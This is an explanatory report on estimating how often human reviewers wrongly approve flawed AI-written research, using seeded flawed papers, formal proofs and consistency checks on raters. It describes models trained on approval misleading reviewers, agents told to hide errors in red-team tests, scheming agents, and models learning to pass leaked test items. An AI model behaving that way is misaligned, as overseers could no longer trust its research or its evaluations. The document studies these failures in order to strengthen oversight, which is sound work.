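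Research papers with flaws that a model introduced during ordinary work are much closer to the target task than exam questions are, because reviewers must judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But two questions are far too few to estimate a reviewer's error rate. Even a rough estimate would take about 50 flawed papers and people who know each project well enough to mark them.

The original authors can also be wrong, or can reject a valid approach because it differs from theirs. The supply of finished research that models haven't seen also runs out as new models train on newly published work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, which have seen less of this research but may make cruder mistakes. They also propose giving agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and seeing how the agents continue it, which would test many separate judgments per project.

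### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics is a better source of known answers. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm results that few people understand. AI systems now prove results at the edge of human knowledge, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. An organiser could show reviewers an AI's ordinary written proof, hide the formal version, and ask whether the argument is right. Such tests could be harder than almost any that human experts could mark.

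Each proof labelled as flawed needs a counterexample or a step that an expert has shown to be wrong, because a proof that nobody has managed to formalise may still be correct. Reviewers should also judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the written theorem, because a program can verify a proof of the wrong claim.

Even a large set of such items would leave the most important judgments untested. Proving a theorem is what Bowkis and colleagues call a crisp task, one with clear criteria for success. Reviewers can't use a proof assistant to check whether an honesty test measures honesty, or how much ten related experiments should reassure them.

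Models can also learn mathematics from the checker's verdicts instead of people's approval. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, when a model rewarded for correctness was wrong, it misled reviewers much less than a model rewarded for their approval did. The rate at which reviewers approve wrong mathematics from a model trained on correctness may therefore underestimate how often they would approve wrong research from a model that has learned to please them.

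### A review programme

An organiser can combine these sources. Suppose a team reviews papers by AI agents and approves 80% of them. It rejects 10% of the papers that experts know to be sound. The organiser also hides flawed papers among the real ones, at three levels of difficulty.

An item's difficulty grade should depend on how long experts took to find the flaw or how specialised their knowledge had to be, not on how much the reviewers disagree. Easy items could come from textbook mistakes, and hard ones from unpublished projects and from agents told to hide errors, as in a red-team exercise Bowkis and colleagues recommend.

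Hidden flaws should be about as common as real ones, because people miss more when flaws are rare. Since nobody knows how common real flaws are, the organiser could run one period with a hidden flaw in every 20 papers and another with one in every five, and see how much the false-approval rate changes. At one in 20, measuring a false-approval rate of 45% to within 10 points takes about 95 flawed papers, or 1,900 reviews. A team of 20 could manage that, but each member would see only about five flawed papers, so the programme could measure the team's rate but not each person's.

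The correction formula then gives a range of results instead of one.

| Basis for the false-approval rate | Rate | Approved papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 10% | 2% |
| Medium items | 25% | 5% |
| Hard items | 45% | 13% |
| Hard items, plus unfamiliar flaws that everyone misses | 56% | 21% |

The last row assumes that one flaw in five is of a kind no test item contains. That share has to be a guess, because the organiser can't count flaws that nobody has thought of. If reviewers caught every unfamiliar flaw instead, the rate would be 36% and 8% of approved papers would be flawed.

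The organiser can also work backwards from the decision. If the developer can tolerate flaws in at most 10% of approved papers, the false-approval rate must be no higher than 40%. The developer then only needs to know whether the real rate is above 40%. The team's rate on the hard items is 45%, and allowing for unfamiliar flaws gives a range of 36% to 56%. Because that range extends above 40%, the team's approval is not enough. The developer could pay for slower reviews, rerun the key experiments independently, or delay deployment. A team that scored 15% on hard items would have much more room for error, though the real papers could still be harder than any test item.

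After each round of training, the organiser should repeat the test with new items from the latest model. A small set of older items, given to reviewers who haven't seen them, would help separate a change in the reviewers from a change in the model. The organiser should keep the items and the verdicts on them out of training, or the model will learn to pass the test. A developer who sees approval rise on known-answer tasks without a rise in correctness, as in Wen and colleagues' data, should stop using the old error rates and should probably stop training on those reviewers' verdicts.

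This programme would catch some failures early, but it can't set an upper limit on the false-approval rate for arguments that no human can follow.

### Questions of value

The discussion so far has treated every output as either flawed or sound, even when nobody could tell which. UK AISI's research agenda likewise assumes that outputs have a quality that somebody could in theory know. For example, somebody could in theory know whether an agent is scheming. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a 1% chance of scheming is low enough to deploy the agent, because that is partly a question of value.

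*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists contested values as an obstacle to human supervision, separate from biased judgment and lack of expertise. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, which they wrote with other researchers, adds that values depend on context, differ between people and change over time. A reviewer who disagrees with the majority on such questions may not be making an error.

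Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains when it makes sense to test the people who rate AI outputs. If their job is to apply the developer's policy, known-answer questions measure how well they do it, and the developer can overrule them. If their job is to give evidence about a fact, agreement between them is a useful check. But if their job is to represent the public's views or decide on the public's behalf, disagreement is expected, and removing people who fail the developer's test questions would replace the public's views with the developer's.

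Even when a question has no wrong answer, an organiser can check whether a person has a stable view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order. They cite a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. In data on harmful AI outputs, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

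That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were more accurate. People who find a question difficult may answer inconsistently because they see good reasons on both sides, and removing them leaves the decision to people with firmer opinions. Consistency checks also miss differences in interpretation. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will look reliable even though they are answering different questions.

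Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate parts and treating each according to its purpose. A safety review could ask how likely the agent is to be scheming and, separately, how much risk is acceptable. Known-answer tasks can help choose reviewers for the first question, but they cannot settle whose views should count on the second, which someone has to decide.
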